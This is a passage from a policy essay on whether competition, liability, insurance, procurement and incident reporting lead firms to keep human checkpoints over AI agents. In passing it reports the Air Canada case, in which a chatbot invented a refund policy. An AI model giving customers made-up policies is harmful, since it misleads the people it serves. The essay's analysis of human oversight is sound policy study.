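All this came after incidents that had embarrassed OpenAI in public. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They complain that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to similar standards, and they want shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The model predicts this for a firm in the second row of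 the table, which bears enough of the harm to want a checkpoint but loses business if it acts alone. OpenAI's statement isn't neutral evidence, since a leading company could also benefit from rules that slow its rivals.

A shared rule also needs a measure that outsiders can check, because a laboratory that can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to the rule is in the same position as if there were no rule. OpenAI proposes to set thresholds partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and the company's own figures come from internal code that nobody else can verify.

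InfoCom also reports a possible exception to the pattern of acting after an incident. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next advanced models by six weeks, and says it made this decision independently of any security incident. If so, a company facing strong competition accepted a delay as a precaution. But it did so after OpenAI's incidents had become public, and a six-week delay is a small loss compared with giving up a market.

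### Courts and insurers

Courts have started to hold firms liable for what their agents tell customers. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Such rulings raise *x* because firms face claims for harm that customers would otherwise have borne.

One such claim costs a firm very little, though. If an agent misleads 1,000 customers, each of whom loses $500, and 20 of them sue and win, the firm pays $10,000 of the $500,000 in harm. That is 2%, far below the 60% the example requires. Class actions and regulators can raise that share by combining many small losses. The tribunal also handled only small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Such a ruling also lets the firm choose how to fix the problem. An airline could have a person check unusual refund promises, but it could also limit the bot to quoting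 the official policy, which is cheaper and probably works better.

Somebody has to suffer a loss before there is a liability case. But firms that read about the ruling can act before they face a case of their own, and that is the main way liability could protect checkpoints.

Insurance can strengthen this pressure or cancel it. Suppose courts would make the firm in the example pay 4 of the outside harm, enough for it to keep the checkpoint. If an insurer covers those 4 and charges every firm the same premium, dropping the checkpoint adds nothing to the firm's costs, and *x* falls back to zero. If the policy excludes harm by AI agents, the firm bears the 4 itself and keeps the checkpoint. The firm also keeps it if the insurer covers the harm but charges at least 3 less to firms with the checkpoint, and the victims are then still paid.

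In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. Insurers set terms for whole groups of customers, so an exclusion can apply to a firm before it has had any incident. But the exclusion treats a firm with careful reviewers the same as a firm with none. A small firm with few assets may also ignore the uninsured risk, since it would go bankrupt before it paid for a large loss.

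To offer a discount for checkpoints, an insurer has to know whether they work. If it asked only whether a person approves large payments, it would reward a manager who approves everything. It could instead ask what share of planted errors the reviewers caught, or send in its own testers. Certificates that covered such tests could give many insurers the same evidence at once. OpenAI says in its policy plans that it backs two California bills that would help develop certification, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Until certificates measure how people and agents perform together, a vendor can hold several and still sell an agent that nobody can stop.

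### Customers who ask for checkpoints

Procurement is the pressure that can most easily act before an incident, because a customer can refuse to sign a contract. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe doubts about agents' reliability and security as a leading obstacle to adoption, in a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. If a checkpoint settles those doubts, the vendor gains customers, which makes *m* negative and favours keeping the checkpoint.

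For this to happen, the contract has to set specific requirements. A firm that buys an invoice agent could require that the payment system block large payments until a named person approves them, that its own staff be able to stop a single run, and that the vendor give notice before changing a default. It could also demand the results of safety tests that the vendor doesn't publish. Anthropic switched firms on its smaller Team plan to the new default in August but left Enterprise customers on the old one to give administrators time to review the change, which suggests that Enterprise buyers have some influence.

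Public bodies can put similar terms into many contracts at once. A European network of public buyers revised its model contract clauses for AI in 2025, and the version for high-risk systems requires suppliers to design those systems so that people can oversee them. A public buyer can adopt the clause without waiting for an accident or for the AI Act's duties to apply. But the clauses are voluntary, and like the Act, they don't guarantee that anybody looks at a given decision.

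Customers also protect themselves first. A bank that buys a credit agent will insist on controls against fraud and data leaks because these would cost it money. It has much less reason to insist that a person read each refusal, because rejected applicants aren't party to the contract. Similarly, the invoice firm's customers care whether their goods arrive on time and won't ask whether the firm still employs clerks who could run its accounts. Customers can therefore influence which vendor wins, but the checkpoints they add are mostly against harm they expect to suffer themselves.

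### Waiting for an incident

Most of the controls at Amazon and OpenAI followed something going wrong. Learning from incidents is sensible, but under competition it can teach firms the wrong lesson. The firm in the example saves 4 a year by dropping the checkpoint and expects to lose 3. Suppose this expected loss is really a 10% chance each year of losing 30. After three years, 73% of the firms that dropped the checkpoint have had no incident:

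0.9³ ≈ 0.73

Of the firms that dropped the checkpoint, 73% have each saved 12 and lost nothing, and may also have won customers. The other 27% have each lost at least 30. A manager who looks at the most profitable firms in the industry will mostly find firms without the checkpoint, and may copy them. If harm to outsiders is equally rare, most of these firms will also look harmless.

Sharing incident reports would correct some of this. A hundred such firms would have about ten incidents a year between them, so every manager could see the risk long before their own firm had an accident. Firms have reasons to keep quiet, as the dispute over Amazon's internal documents suggests, so a regulator or insurer would probably have to require the reports. Knowing the risk may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues find that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods,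 and they call for stronger incentives and accountability.

Slow harms don't produce an incident to report. When a firm's last experienced bookkeeper retires, its systems keep running and that year's profit rises. No alarm goes off when a loan refusal goes unread, either. An industry could share all its accident reports and still find no reason in them to keep experienced bookkeepers or people who read loan refusals.
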